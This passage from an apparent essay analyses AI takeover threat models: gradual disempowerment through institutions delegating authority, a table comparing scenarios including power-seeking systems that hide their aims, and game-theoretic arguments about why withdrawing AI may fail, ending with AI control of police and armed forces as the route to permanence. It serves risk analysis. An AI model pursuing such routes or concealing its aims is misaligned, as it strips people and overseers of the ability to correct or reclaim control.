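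AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies loses less if its citizens are poor or unhappy, and one with automated police has less to fear from their protests. Rulers in some oil-rich countries are already in a similar position because they depend little on taxes from the public. The changes would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed human workers could lobby for laws that suited them, and media produced mostly by AI could persuade people that the arrangement was natural.

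In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) describes a cash machine that can also manage a bank's computers, help set its strategy and advise its customers, all more cheaply than people can. The bank would have no obvious reason to keep employing anyone. It could hand over this work without anyone being reckless, since each decision to delegate might be sensible on its own and shareholders might replace a director who refused.

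Retired people are a counterexample to the simple argument that people who lose their economic usefulness automatically lose power. They do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live in states that still rely on workers, and that the institutions protecting their votes, such as courts and election offices, have human staff. No society has yet tried to keep the vote meaningful when nearly everybody is economically dispensable.

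| Scenario | Does it need theft or secrecy? | Does it need a system that seeks power? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of vulnerability, then misalignment | Not to reach the state | Yes, if it is to end in takeover | People keep widening access until a failure would be catastrophic |
| State of vulnerability, then a pure malfunction | No | No | The same, and people cannot repair the damage |
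| *What failure looks like*, first part | No | No | People keep delegating and cannot correct the measures they use |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | No theft, but the systems hide their aims | Yes | People come to depend on more systems than they could do without |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No | No | People keep delegating, and cannot take authority back once institutions stop needing them |

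These scenarios hardly depend on what a system can do on its first day, but they do depend on what people decide later. A chat system with no tools can still give advice, and people can come to follow it on one subject after another. The probability *g* that someone grants the position a scenario assumes is then the product of the probabilities of many separate grants. If a scenario needs eight successive grants, and each has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all eight is about 43%.

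That may be too low, because there are many institutions and a scenario doesn't need all of them to delegate in the same order. A bank that refuses to delegate can lose its customers to one that agrees. Still, dropping the premise about AI systems' motives does not by itself make a scenario probable, because the scenario then depends on the premise that people will keep handing over authority and be unable to get it back.

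It is also debatable whether all of these outcomes are takeovers. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how power could end up with companies and governments that run on AI, even if no AI system sought that power or even represents that it holds it. "Takeover" suggests a more deliberate event, though the difference would be small for people who had lost their say over the future.

### Whether people could take authority back

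People granted these permissions, so it seems people could withdraw them. A company can cancel a contract, a regulator can suspend a licence and a parliament can pass a law. Societies have given up profitable technologies, including asbestos and leaded petrol, after learning how harmful they were.

Events in July showed that permissions can shrink as well as grow. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem. AISI disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models, and it now requires a positive reason before connecting a cybersecurity test to the internet. But hardly anyone outside the organisations relied on these tests, and halting them delayed some research. Withdrawing AI from a health service that had dismissed half its administrators would be more disruptive.

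One reply to the objection is that competition can keep companies delegating to AI even when all of them would be better off stopping. Suppose ten companies compete, and each one that hands its decisions to AI gains 5 units of profit but imposes a cost of 1 on every company, itself included, perhaps because the market becomes harder for people to understand and supervise. If all ten delegate, each ends up with 5 − 10 = −5. A company that withdraws alone gives up its gain of 5 and saves only the 1 it was costing itself, so it ends up with −9. Each would have 0 if they all withdrew together, but no company can bring that about alone.

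A government could solve the problem for these ten companies with a law that applied to all of them. But governments also compete, and a country that withdrew AI from its industry or armed forces might fall behind one that did not. Governments would need an agreement that let each check whether the others were complying. Such agreements are hard to achieve, though states have managed them for some weapons.

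Even an institution with no competitors may fail to withdraw a system because it has come to depend on it. Suppose a failure would cost the institution 100, and withdrawing the system would cost 2 while experienced staff can still take over the work. Withdrawal is worthwhile once the chance of failure is above 2%. A few years later those staff have left, nobody has trained replacements, and withdrawal would cost 40, so the chance of failure has to exceed 40%. The institution still has the legal right to withdraw the system, but it needs much stronger evidence of danger to justify doing so. If its evidence comes mainly from the system's own reports, it may never have enough.

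Institutions can slow this process. They can keep some staff in practice, as airlines do with pilots who mostly fly on autopilot, and they can rehearse running without the system. They can also transfer authority from one AI system to another from a different developer, which is far easier than going back to people. Switching systems would be a good defence against a single misaligned system, as long as the replacement did not share the fault, but it does nothing about gradual disempowerment, which results from relying on AI at all.

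These replies show only that people would have to make sacrifices to recover their authority, not that they could never recover it, and a takeover has to be permanent. A society that found its dependence intolerable could decide to accept those sacrifices, as countries accept enormous ones in wartime. Anyone who argues that a takeover could happen gradually has to explain why such a decision would fail. The most obvious explanation is that AI systems would by then also run the police, the armed forces and the power stations, so nobody could enforce the decision against them. As long as people staff those services, a government still has the means to take back authority.
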